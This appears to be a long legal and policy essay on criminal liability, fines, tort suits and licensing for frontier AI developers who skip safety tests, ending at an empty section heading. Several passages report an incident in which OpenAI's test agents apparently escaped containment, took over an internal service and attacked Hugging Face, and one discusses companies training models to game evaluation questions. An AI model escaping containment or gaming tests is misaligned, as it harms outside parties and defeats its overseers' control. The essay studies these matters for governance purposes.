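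One problem with the alcohol limit is that drivers do not know how much alcohol is in their blood, as Lee (2021) points out in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*. Lee cites a study in which 37 per cent of participants over the limit felt no buzz or only a slight one. A testing rule is fairer in this respect, because an executive can ask whether a test was run. But a rule makes a duty precise only if following it is a good way of fulfilling the duty. Frontier models change quickly, so a list of approved tests may soon be out of date. A company that skips an obsolete test and runs a better one has taken the care that the rule was meant to secure, as Rhea did.

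Breaking the rule might also be a way of cheating competitors, though they are not the main victims. If four companies each spend two weeks on a required test and a fifth skips it, the fifth gets to market first because the others obeyed. Green's book *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* treats cheating as one of the everyday wrongs behind white-collar crime, along with deception, coercion, exploitation and promise-breaking. Cheating explains why rivals would resent the fifth company. But the main reason to require a test for biological weapons is to protect the public, and a company that exposes millions of people to danger mainly wrongs those people. The cheating explanation also fails if the company has no close rivals, if none of them obeys the rule, or if it spent more on its own test than the official one would have cost.

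Duff has suggested that the fault is arrogance. Drivers who speed because they trust their own skill exempt themselves from a rule they expect everyone else to follow, which Duff calls "civic arrogance". The idea fits AI developers rather well. A company that decides its model is too safe to need the test is judging its own case with a lot of money at stake, and outsiders can check its confidence only with the test it declined to run. Even Rhea is guilty of some arrogance, because the officials who issue permits cannot tell in advance which chemists are as good as they think they are.

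But arrogance is a minor vice, and five years in prison is a severe punishment for it. According to Duff, Husak argues that people who accept the wrongness requirement cannot justify *mala prohibita* at all. In *Overcriminalization*, Husak is milder and allows some of these offences, but only if the reasons for the prohibition also justify "hard treatment and stigma" (quoted by Gardner). The need for orderly paperwork may justify a permit rule without justifying prison for someone who ignored the rule but acted safely. The *Model Penal Code*'s dismissal rule might help Rhea, because she threatened none of the harm that the permit exists to prevent, but she would depend on a judge to apply it after prosecutors had charged her.

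Lee separates these considerations by treating an offender's total culpability as the sum of the culpability of the act itself and the culpability of disobeying the law. For a company that skips a required test, this sum has four possible results.

| | The company knows it is breaking the rule | The company does not know |
|---|---|---|
| It has reason to think the model is dangerous | Blame for the danger and for disobedience | Blame for the danger |
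| It reasonably believes the model is safe | Blame for disobedience | No blame |

The company with the crashed software belongs in the bottom right cell. Lee concludes that disobedience cannot justify strict liability, because people who unknowingly break a rule are not disobeying it. Rhea belongs in the bottom left cell, where Lee bases blame on a duty to support just institutions. He applies this duty case by case, since few philosophers think people have a duty to obey every law on every occasion.

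Lee also warns that the same conviction can cover people who deserve very different amounts of blame. If a statute created an offence called "endangering the public with an untested model", Rhea's counterpart would carry the same label as a company that ignored clear signs of danger. Drafters could avoid this by reserving that label, and the prison sentence, for companies in the top row. A knowing breach by a company that reasonably believed its model was safe would then be a lesser offence or lead only to civil penalties.

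### Lying, gambling and honest mistakes

Green looks for a guilty state of mind, harmfulness and wrongfulness in a white-collar crime. In this account, conduct is wrongful when it breaks everyday moral norms. These norms are a useful guide to development practices because they do not depend on any approved list of tests.

Lying to a regulator is the clearest example of a practice wrong enough to be punished. If a company says that its model failed to produce instructions for a weapon when it in fact succeeded, the regulator may let a dangerous product reach the public. The lie is wrong in itself, even if the form it appears on is new. Lee and Sarch make this point about tax returns, which nobody could lie on before the government introduced them. Cheating on a test can be just as bad, because a company that trains its model to recognize the test questions produces a misleading result without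 writing a false sentence.

It is sometimes unclear whether a company has deceived an evaluator. Berman, in *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, distinguishes offences that are puzzling throughout, such as insider trading, from those that are puzzling only in borderline cases. Deceiving an evaluator is the second kind. Falsifying a score is plainly wrong, but a company that reports the average of ten runs and leaves out the worst one may be deceiving the evaluator or following ordinary statistical practice.

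Conscious risk-taking is harder to judge, because people often take risks knowingly and often should. A surgeon may operate knowing that one patient in fifty dies. An executive also takes a known risk by releasing a model after reading that a test for dangerous abilities was inconclusive. Whether the release was wrong depends on Feinberg's weighing of danger against value, and on how easily the company could have reduced the danger first. Lying is a simpler basis for an offence because courts can judge it without this weighing.

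An honest mistake is not a wrong, even if its consequences are worse than those of a lie. A careful team may misread an ambiguous result, or approve a safeguard that fails in a way no expert predicted. But an honest mistake can become a wrong if people knowingly leave it uncorrected. Suppose an engineer discovers, a week after the release, that the testing software had crashed. Until then, nobody is to blame. If the engineer tells the managers and they leave the model running unchecked to avoid embarrassment, they knowingly risk other people's lives. An offence that covered only the decision to release the model would not cover their blameworthy decision to keep it running.

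### What the leaders' own warnings prove

The leaders of AI companies, unlike those of most accused polluters and manufacturers, have warned the public about their own products. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

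Prosecutors could use these warnings to show awareness, since an executive who signed the statement cannot credibly testify that they never considered the possibility of catastrophe. But recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk from the conduct charged, not just knowledge that a technology is dangerous in general. Nearly all drivers know that cars kill people, and that knowledge does not make them all reckless. Similarly, signing a statement about AI as a whole does not show that an executive knew a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

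Awareness of a risk also doesn't show whether taking it was justified. Suppose a chief executive has written that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. If that risk were spread evenly over 1,000 model releases by all companies, each release would carry a chance of about 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example with that level of risk, releasing the model did more good than harm, but skipping the test caused more deaths than it prevented. With the same awareness, the executive could therefore be justified in releasing the model after the test, but would not be justified in releasing it without the test.

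Leaders who warn about the dangers of AI usually add that having a careful company at the frontier makes the technology safer. That claim may be mistaken or self-serving, but it is an argument that the risk is worth taking, and a court could not treat the warning as a confession while ignoring the argument. Treating warnings as confessions would also give executives a reason to stop giving them, because a company that had never mentioned danger would be safer from prosecution than one that had been frank about it.

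Records about the particular system are much better evidence. In the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would learn little from what OpenAI's leaders have written about extinction. They would look at the internal warnings that preceded the intrusion, who read them, and why testing resumed. If the responsible leaders did not understand those warnings, as OpenAI maintains, they might have been negligent but were probably not reckless. The on-call staff who let the run continue may have consciously taken a risk or made an honest misjudgement, depending on what they believed about the agents at the time.

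### Rivals would build it anyway

Criminal courts seldom accept the argument that an act made no difference because someone else would have done it. A getaway driver, for example, is guilty even if the gang had three other drivers available. A developer would therefore be unlikely to escape liability for a dangerous release by arguing that a competitor would have released something similar within weeks. Commercial pressure, such as the risk of losing customers, does not amount to duress either, because the *Model Penal Code* limits that defence to people who act under threats of unlawful force.

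Still, the argument has some merit. Duff discusses an example from Victor Tadros in which so many people carry knives that it is permissible to carry one for self-defence. The state then makes carrying knives a crime, most people stop, and nobody needs one for protection any longer. Tadros concludes that the criminal law can make conduct wrong that was not wrong before. AI companies could describe their situation similarly. While rivals rush, a company that slows down alone may simply lose influence to less careful competitors, but it would not have that reason to hurry if an enforced law slowed them all.

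Duff replies that carrying a knife becomes a presumptive wrong once a legitimate rule forbids it, even if officials enforce the rule poorly. The person who carries one then needs a justification, which self-defence can provide if the need is real. A developer should have to meet the same standard by showing that a specific rival was about to release a comparable and more dangerous model, that releasing its own model would reduce the danger, and that it could not have run the test first. A race may explain why a company builds a powerful model at all, but the excuse will usually fail on the last condition because a two-week test rarely decides who wins.

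The excuse is stronger when the rivals are in countries where the rule does not apply, since an American or British statute cannot slow them. That is a good argument for an international agreement, and perhaps against a national ban on building some type of model. But it hardly excuses skipping an inexpensive test, because foreign rivals' carelessness does not make the company's own model any safer.

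### Experts disagree about the danger

Disagreement among experts can make a developer less culpable. An executive who has read the evidence carefully and concluded, along with many independent scientists, that a model is harmless is not reckless in releasing it, even if that conclusion turns out to be wrong. English civil law treats doctors similarly. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent merely because other doctors reject it. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A similar standard would protect a developer whose judgement reputable outsiders shared, but not one that consulted six experts and kept only the report of the one who approved.

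How far uncertainty excuses a company depends on what the experts disagree about. Some think advanced AI could end human civilization and others consider this a fantasy, and no test a company can run before a release will settle that dispute. But a company can investigate whether a particular model gives useful answers to questions about making a virus. An executive who cites uncertainty as a reason not to investigate is relying on ignorance that the company could have reduced. Uncertainty is therefore a better excuse for a company that tested its model and misjudged an ambiguous result than for one that never tested it.

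Some developers will also disagree with the rule itself. Duff considers a hunter who sincerely thinks a hunting ban is a mistake. He would not ask the hunter to adopt the majority's moral opinion, but he thinks a citizen should respect the law's democratic credentials and obey it while continuing to argue against it. Companies have ample opportunity to argue, since they can lobby legislators and publish their evidence. But a developer would deserve very little blame for skipping a required test for an ability its model plainly could not have, such as image generation in a text-only model.

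### Everyone in the industry does it

Companies often judge their precautions by those of their competitors, and a practice can become normal before anyone has shown that it is safe. An American court rejected common practice as a defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tugs carried them. The court still held the owners liable, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. There is more reason to doubt industry norms in frontier AI, where a norm may be the practice of a handful of firms that are all under pressure to release quickly.

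Common practice can still reduce an individual's blame, because only a gross departure from law-abiding conduct counts as reckless. If every frontier company releases models after the same brief check and no law requires more, an executive who does the same may be too complacent, but may not have departed grossly from any standard they could have known. A clear testing rule removes most of this excuse, because the executive then knows what the law requires, whatever competitors do.

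If the company's competitors break the rule too, it can complain that prosecutors singled it out. According to Gardner, Husak is especially critical of criminal laws so broad that officials can use them against people chosen for other reasons. A prosecutor could charge only the developer that had angered the government. That would be an abuse of power and a reason for courts to examine the prosecutor's choice, but it would not make the company's conduct harmless or its executives innocent.

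## When do civil penalties and lawsuits fall short?

A company that falsifies the result of its weapons test has done something dangerous and plainly wrong, so an offence covering this would meet the requirements of harm and wrongfulness. But if a heavy fine from a regulator would deter other companies just as well, it is hard to justify sending anyone to prison. This is the reasoning behind the principle of last resort, under which lawmakers should consider milder measures before criminal punishment. For frontier AI, those measures include civil penalties, lawsuits by victims and court orders to stop unsafe development.

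### Trying milder measures, or judging them in advance

Jareborg's *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)* ranks the state's options in a rough order of preference. The state should start by presuming that it ought not to interfere. If it must interfere, it should prefer support, insurance and licences to coercion. If it must impose sanctions, private lawsuits may be better than administrative penalties, and punishment comes last.

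A legislature could try milder measures first, or it could judge in advance that they would fail. Jareborg thinks it is unrealistic to require a trial. Laws against murder are not illegitimate just because no state tried relying on fines first.

Irreversible harm is another reason not to insist on trying civil penalties before criminal ones. If civil penalties fail to make a company test whether its model can help someone build biological weapons, the evidence of failure could be an epidemic. Still, legislators can learn a lot before any such disaster, because the immediate purpose of penalties is to make companies comply, and officials can observe compliance. The penalties are probably working if every developer runs the required tests for two years, but not if several skip the tests, pay the penalty and carry on. Trying civil penalties first therefore makes more sense for a duty to test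 or report than for a ban on building a system that nobody might be able to control once it exists.

Judging in advance has the opposite weakness of being too easy. Any legislator can announce that fines will not work, and Jareborg points out that nobody can check afterwards whether a particular offence was needed, because the goals of criminal laws are so vague. As a safeguard, Jareborg says legislators should favour liberty when in doubt and create a crime only if the reasons for it clearly outweigh the reasons against. With catastrophic risks, however, leniency can also be a terrible mistake. *Ultima Ratio as a Constitutional Principle* argues that some constitutional doctrines favour criminalization and may even oblige a state to criminalize something. A reasonable compromise is to let legislators judge in advance but require them to say exactly how the milder measure would fail.

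Jareborg suggests that a state may have no need to criminalize conduct if the potential offenders are few and easy to identify, because officials can then control them individually. Frontier AI fits this description unusually well because it has only a handful of developers, which is a problem for those who want to make unsafe development a crime. But officials can know who the developers are without knowing what they are doing. Even OpenAI's leaders misjudged the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and an inspector who visited once a year would not have done better.

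Douglas Husak, whose limits on criminalization came up earlier, doubts that the principle restrains legislators much. Applying it requires judging whether another measure would achieve the same purpose, and people disagree about what the purpose of a criminal law is. Husak argues in *Applying Ultima Ratio* that if the only aim is to prevent certain conduct, fines can be a full alternative to prison. If the aim is also to condemn the conduct, they can't, since modern states have no other acceptable way to condemn people as forcefully as prison does. In the running example, a fine might prevent a company from filing late reports, and that would be enough. If the company hid evidence of a weapons risk from the regulator, many people would consider even an effective fine the wrong response, because it would reduce a serious deception to an expense.

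Husak also objects that the last-resort principle treats crimes and other measures as alternatives, when states rarely have to choose between them. States can use both, and the combination will usually prevent more harm than either alone. On this view, a well-designed civil penalty does not make a crime redundant if the crime would still prevent some further breaches. That is true, but nearly any threat of prison would prevent a few more breaches of nearly any rule, and the principle was meant to identify when such a small improvement is not worth the prison sentences. Husak (2026), in *Should the criminal law be a last resort?*, reports that fewer theorists now endorse the principle and calls its value for reform minimal. It is more useful than that in a new field of regulation, because legislators who apply it have to examine the penalties they already have.

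### What law reformers would ask a legislature

Two official bodies have tried to make the principle usable. One is the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Its *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) proposed that a harm should count as serious enough for a crime only if a court could justifiably imprison someone for a first offence, and not just in extreme circumstances, or if the wrongdoing calls for an unlimited fine. It also proposed repealing minor offences wherever a civil penalty was likely to punish and deter just as well. Because the civil penalty need only be likely to work as well, officials may judge this in advance, without an experiment.

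The commission's reasons were mostly practical. Environmental and workplace safety regulators had told an earlier review that many cases took most of a year to get from discovery to prosecution, and that judges often lacked the specialized knowledge to choose a suitable sentence. Some offences were rarely prosecuted. Between 1998 and 2004, prosecutors brought about one case a year under a law against employing illegal migrant workers, and the government later gave immigration officials the power to impose fixed civil penalties instead. Jeremy Horder, who led the project, said that civil penalties were quicker and cheaper but not "a soft option", because they could exceed court fines (*Scrap low-level criminal offences in regulatory fields, says Law Commission*, Local Government Lawyer).

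Tombs and Whyte argued in *Corporate or criminal?* that the law had consistently failed to hold companies to account for crimes and that the commission's proposals would make matters worse. Yet Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which prosecutes companies for endangering workers, agreed with the commission that criminal law should be reserved for the most serious offences (reply printed in Law Commission, 2015). The proposals never got much further, and years later the project page for the Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* still listed its status as "analysis of responses".

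The commission also proposed that the case for requiring a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness or knowledge, is stronger the further an act is from any harm and the less serious that harm is. Skipping a safety evaluation is several steps from an attack, which strengthens the case for a demanding requirement, but the seriousness of the possible attack weakens it. The commission gave no rule for weighing these two factors.

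The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Recommendations* set out a separate test for companies. They make civil regulation the normal response and allow a corporate crime on any of five grounds: the conduct warrants condemnation, the stigma of crime would be appropriate, a civil penalty would not deter enough, the potential harm justifies a criminal offense, or the public interest otherwise requires prosecuting the company. Because one ground is enough, this test is weaker than a last-resort principle. A legislature could criminalize deploying untested frontier models because of the potential harm, even if fines were enough to deter it.

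The full report, ALRC (2020), adds that where a civil penalty and a crime cover the same conduct, laws should generally require prosecutors to prove something more for the crime, such as knowledge or recklessness. The ALRC makes an exception for grave risks where knowledge is hard to prove, as in workplace safety, because a crime without a fault requirement puts more pressure on companies to take precautions. Australian regulators disliked the model as first proposed because they feared that losing flexibility would hinder their work. One suggestion was that in many cases nobody would enforce the law at all.

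Australian officials have a manual for drafting offences, the Attorney-General's Department's *Guide to Framing Commonwealth Offences, Infringement Notices and Enforcement Powers*. Departments should consult the government's criminal lawyers before proceeding with a draft that conflicts with the manual's fundamental principles. According to the ALRC's *Fault elements*, the manual's position is that punishing people for actions they did not intend or consequences they did not foresee is generally neither fair nor useful. The usual exception is for people who took an unjustified risk, so an executive who recklessly released an untested model could still face punishment.

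### The penalties that developers already face

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The act does not prescribe a particular test for biological weapons, but a company that promised such a test in its framework and then skipped it would be in breach. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

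New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would reduce these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

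The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a developer breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so none of the three laws has been enforceable long enough to show much about how companies respond.

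The American laws are also vulnerable. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override it or a judge can strike it down. If that happened to the California and New York laws and Congress put nothing in their place, it would be hard to argue that milder measures had failed, because the government would have removed them.

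A federal replacement might work more slowly than regulators would like. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial in federal court, so the agency can't bring such cases before its own judges. The majority reasoned that the claim closely resembled common-law fraud and that the penalties were meant to punish and deter. The Court left standing a 1977 decision that let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules, which had no counterpart in the common law. A federal fine for lying to a safety evaluator would resemble the fraud case, while a fine for skipping a required test would be closer to the workplace safety case. *Jarkesy* does not affect California's attorney general, who has to go to court anyway, but it weakens the claim that civil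 penalties are always faster than prosecution.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that people weigh the gains from an offence against the likely punishment. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed this into a general theory of law enforcement. In its simplest form, suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule and has a probability p of paying a fine F. Its expected profit from breaking the rule is G − pF, compared with zero if it complies. A company that cares only about expected profit will therefore break the rule whenever G is greater than pF.

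Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion is deciding whether to skip a two-week test. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, equals about 26 minutes of its turnover. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million. The table shows how likely the fine must be to make skipping the test unprofitable.

| Gain from skipping the test | Probability needed with a $1 million fine | Probability needed with a $600 million fine |
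|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.08% |
| $8 million | No probability is enough | 1.3% |
| $80 million | No probability is enough | 13% |
| $800 million | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

A gain of $8 million is modest for a company of this size. Launching two weeks early would bring in about that much if it raised turnover by 1 per cent over those two weeks. The $1 million fine could not deter such a company even if regulators caught every breach. California's attorney general might count several violations in one release, but even if detection were certain, there would have to be more than eight for the fines to outweigh the gain. A fine of $1 million a day, as in one federal proposal, would at least grow the longer the breach lasted.

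The formula leaves out some losses that make companies more cautious. A penalty can alarm customers and investors and make it harder to recruit researchers, many of whom care about safety. Those losses belong in F, and for some developers they may be larger than the fine. The formula also leaves out an incentive to be less cautious, since the managers who choose to skip the test may collect their bonuses long before the shareholders pay the fine.

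A regulator might want the company to bear the full cost it imposes on others, rather than just make the breach unprofitable. That requires a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of paying it. In the earlier example, skipping the test added 50 expected deaths. American agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, and at $10 million the expected harm is $500 million. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the fine would have to be $1 billion, well above 3 per cent of this company's turnover. But to make the company run the test, the expected fine only has to exceed what the company gains by skipping it, and a fine of $600 million is enough in most rows of the table.

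### When money runs out

*Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) explains why a state might need prison as well as fines. Society loses little from a fine, which mostly moves money from one owner to another. Prison is expensive to run and takes years of freedom and work from the prisoner. The state should therefore use fines as much as possible, and consider prison when fines cannot deter. Fines are more likely to fail if the offender has few assets, stands to gain a lot or has a good chance of escaping punishment. Prison is more worthwhile if the act is likely to cause great harm.

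Fines can fail to deter a small developer because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $30 million expects to gain $40 million by releasing an untested model, and has an even chance of being caught. Its expected loss is at most $15 million, even if the fine is $1 billion. The ALRC describes a similar problem with Australian pension funds. The companies that run them are often shells with no assets of their own, so a fine against one may go unpaid. The ALRC's answer was to rely more on removing licences, banning the companies from the business and taking proceedings against their directors. Prison, then, isn't necessarily the next step when fines fail.

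Shavell's argument weighs against prison for the largest developers, because a company with a turnover of $20 billion can pay a $600 million fine. A legislature that has capped its penalties at $1 million has little basis for concluding that fines do not work. The obvious first step is to raise the cap. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for this company would be $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter a developer from pursuing even the $800 million gain in the last row of the table if the chance of paying it were above 40 per cent.

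Larger fines eventually become hard to impose or too small to deter. A fine that bankrupted a developer would also hurt employees, customers and pension savers, so officials may decline to impose it. Some expected gains may also be too large for any fine to offset. A chief executive who believes that the first company to build a superhuman system will dominate the world economy might consider a $2 billion fine worth paying. The expected gain could be trillions of dollars, and to deter them the fine would have to exceed everything the company owns. This is the best economic argument for threatening individuals with prison, though it applies only to a few decisions with enormous stakes and doesn't cover ordinary ones such as whether to launch two weeks early.

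### What studies of companies have found

In the formula, doubling a fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, since either doubles the expected cost. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the two are not interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that there is much better evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters crime than that severe sentences do.

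There is less evidence about companies. In *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined earlier studies, sorting them by whether they examined new laws, punishments, regulators' work such as inspections, or several measures together. Laws and punishments on their own had weak or inconsistent effects. Combinations of measures deterred crime most consistently. The ALRC cites the review as one reason to doubt that civil penalties deter as well as their supporters assume, and calls for more research.

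The review is a poor guide to how a frontier developer would react to a particular penalty. The studies it combined covered very different industries and kinds of misconduct, and few of the companies in them had as much to gain from speed as an AI developer in a race. Better-behaved companies may also attract fewer penalties, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of punishment from the behaviour that led to it. Still, the result about combinations supports Husak's point that states should not expect one sanction to be enough. It gives no particular support to prison, and a legislature that took the review seriously would probably spend any additional money on inspectors.

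### Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Victims can sue even if no regulator acts. Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injuries, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that such a company would have to pay. They wrote this two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

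Lawsuits have some advantages over regulation. Judges can consider each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and dozens of courts are harder for a company to influence than one regulator. Tort law also strengthens safety statutes, because courts often treat a breach as strong evidence of carelessness. In the running example, a company that skipped a required test would find it very hard to defend itself if someone then used its model to make a weapon.

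Victims who sue have to prove what caused their injury. If a criminal empties someone's bank account, the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one. Cases can take years, most settle before a judge clarifies the law, and courts in some states may refuse to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal did with its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

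The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, wants to remove some of these obstacles. Its model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every precaution. A harm would qualify if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, destroyed more than $1 billion of property or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defense that the AI model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then claim a share from the others.

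Strict liability is much easier to defend in civil law than in criminal law. A judge who orders a careful company to compensate the people it injured decides who bears the loss without declaring anyone a criminal, and there is a good case that the company that profited should bear it before the victims do. But the bill would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which did far too little damage to qualify. Its civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for disruption of critical infrastructure, would add little to the compensation for damage large enough to qualify.

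Liability cannot fully deter a company from risking harms that would exceed its wealth. As assumed earlier, releasing an untested model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a death, the damage would be $10 trillion, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most $100 million, a tenth of the expected damage. Running the test would halve the risk, reducing the expected damage by $500 million but the company's expected liability by only $50 million. If skipping the test brings in $80 million, the company will skip it, even if strict liability covers every death and victims are certain to win in court.

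Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. The company would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the victims. Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 1,000 minor incidents for every disaster that costs $10 trillion. Each minor incident should then cost the company an extra $10 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could afford. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would examine their precautions.

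This is clever, and probably the best available answer to the problem of limited assets, but judges would have trouble setting the amount. Nobody knows how many near misses there are for each AI catastrophe, and a tenfold error in that ratio would produce a tenfold error in the damages. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of punitive damages will be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If an incident like the one at Hugging Face did $5 million of damage, nine times that would be $45 million, less than half a percent of $10 billion. The Court has let juries consider the harm that someone's conduct was likely to cause, though, which leaves some room for the larger awards Weil proposes. Very large awards would also raise a question of fairness, because they punish without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

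Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, and follow the protocol before release. A developer that followed its own poor protocol could therefore be negligent, contribute to 100 deaths and owe the victims nothing. Supporters could say that the bill encourages openness and spares careful companies from ruin, but a state that adopted this rule would give up one of the milder measures that are supposed to come before prison.

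### Ordering a company to stop

A court order can prevent harm that no later payment could undo. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that non-profits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

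The case faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition statute must show they have lost money or property, which is difficult if the disaster has not happened. The leaders' general warnings would be weak evidence, just as they would be in a prosecution. The order the plaintiffs want would also halt an entire industry, including careful companies and harmless research. Judges are usually reluctant to issue such a broad order unless a statute clearly authorizes it. A request to stop one company from releasing one untested model would be far easier to grant.

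British regulators can already obtain something similar without a lawsuit. Under a 2008 statute described by the Law Commission, ministers can let regulators issue stop notices, which forbid an activity until the business has taken specified steps, such as making it safer. Disobeying a notice is a crime. The Law Commission also proposed letting judges suspend a prosecution until the regulator had tried such measures. Officials would then treat criminal law as a last resort when dealing with each company, as well as when writing the statute. A developer that skipped its test would first be ordered to run it, and only someone who defied the order would face prison. That person could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rule, and prosecutors would have a much simpler case to prove.

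The arrangement works only if officials hear about the danger in time. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A stop notice on 6 July could have kept the company from resuming testing until it had fixed its containment. Even if the discovery counted as a reportable incident in California, the 15-day deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force, the deadline would have been 8 July, leaving officials three days to act before the attack.

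## What can licensing do that punishment cannot?

Licensing involves officials earlier than a stop notice can. A developer needs permission before it deploys a model, so it cannot lawfully deploy one without running the biological weapons test, even if nobody outside the company knows the test hasn't been run. Governments already license reactors, medicines and banks, and several members of Congress want to license frontier AI too.

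### From application to withdrawal

A legislature first has to decide what needs permission. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, while a bank charter covers the whole company. An AI developer might need permission to train a model, to use it internally, to release it, or to operate at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually get approval in advance, as they must for rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would have developers apply before development begins and deal with the regulator at every stage, as drug companies do.

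The applicant then submits evidence, often as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the running example, the company could argue that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, or that the model could help but its safeguards would prevent it from doing so. The company must support each claim with test results, and the examiner can reject the case or ask for more tests.

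A licence usually comes with conditions. For a frontier developer, these might include protecting the model from theft, retesting it after major changes, and keeping agents isolated during evaluations. Better isolation might have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

Inspectors check whether the company meets its license conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, where they can check for problems without waiting for a report. An inspector at OpenAI could have seen the monitoring alert of 27 June, though they might have misjudged it as the staff did.

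If something goes wrong, the regulator can suspend the licence or withdraw it permanently. The American health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, and the manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. For AI, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Regulators can also let a licence expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would perform very large training runs only with a current digital licence, so an authority could stop a developer's runs by refusing to renew the licence.

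### Who has to prove what

Licensing can block a release when the evidence of safety is uncertain, because an applicant must show that its model is safe. Suppose the company does run its test, the results are ambiguous, and experts put the chance that the safeguards would hold at 70 per cent. If the company released the model and prosecutors charged it with endangering the public, they would probably lose, because a 30 per cent chance of danger is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a regulator should refuse a licence on the same evidence, because a 70 per cent chance of safety is far from showing that the model is safe.

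The main advantage of licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits frontier AI because the developer holds most of the evidence. This is fairer than reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial, because a company that fails to get a licence loses time and money, but nobody goes to prison or carries the stigma of a conviction. The drawback is that regulators will sometimes hold back harmless models because their developers can't yet prove them harmless.

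Licensing can also deal with danger that is nobody's fault. If a careful developer's model turns out to help people poison a town's water, the regulator can suspend it the same day without condemning anyone. The same applies to the company whose testing software crashed. An American court would probably treat the suspension as a civil measure, because under a licensing law the reasoning in *Hudson* would apply to AI as well as it does to banking.

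### The developer who never applies

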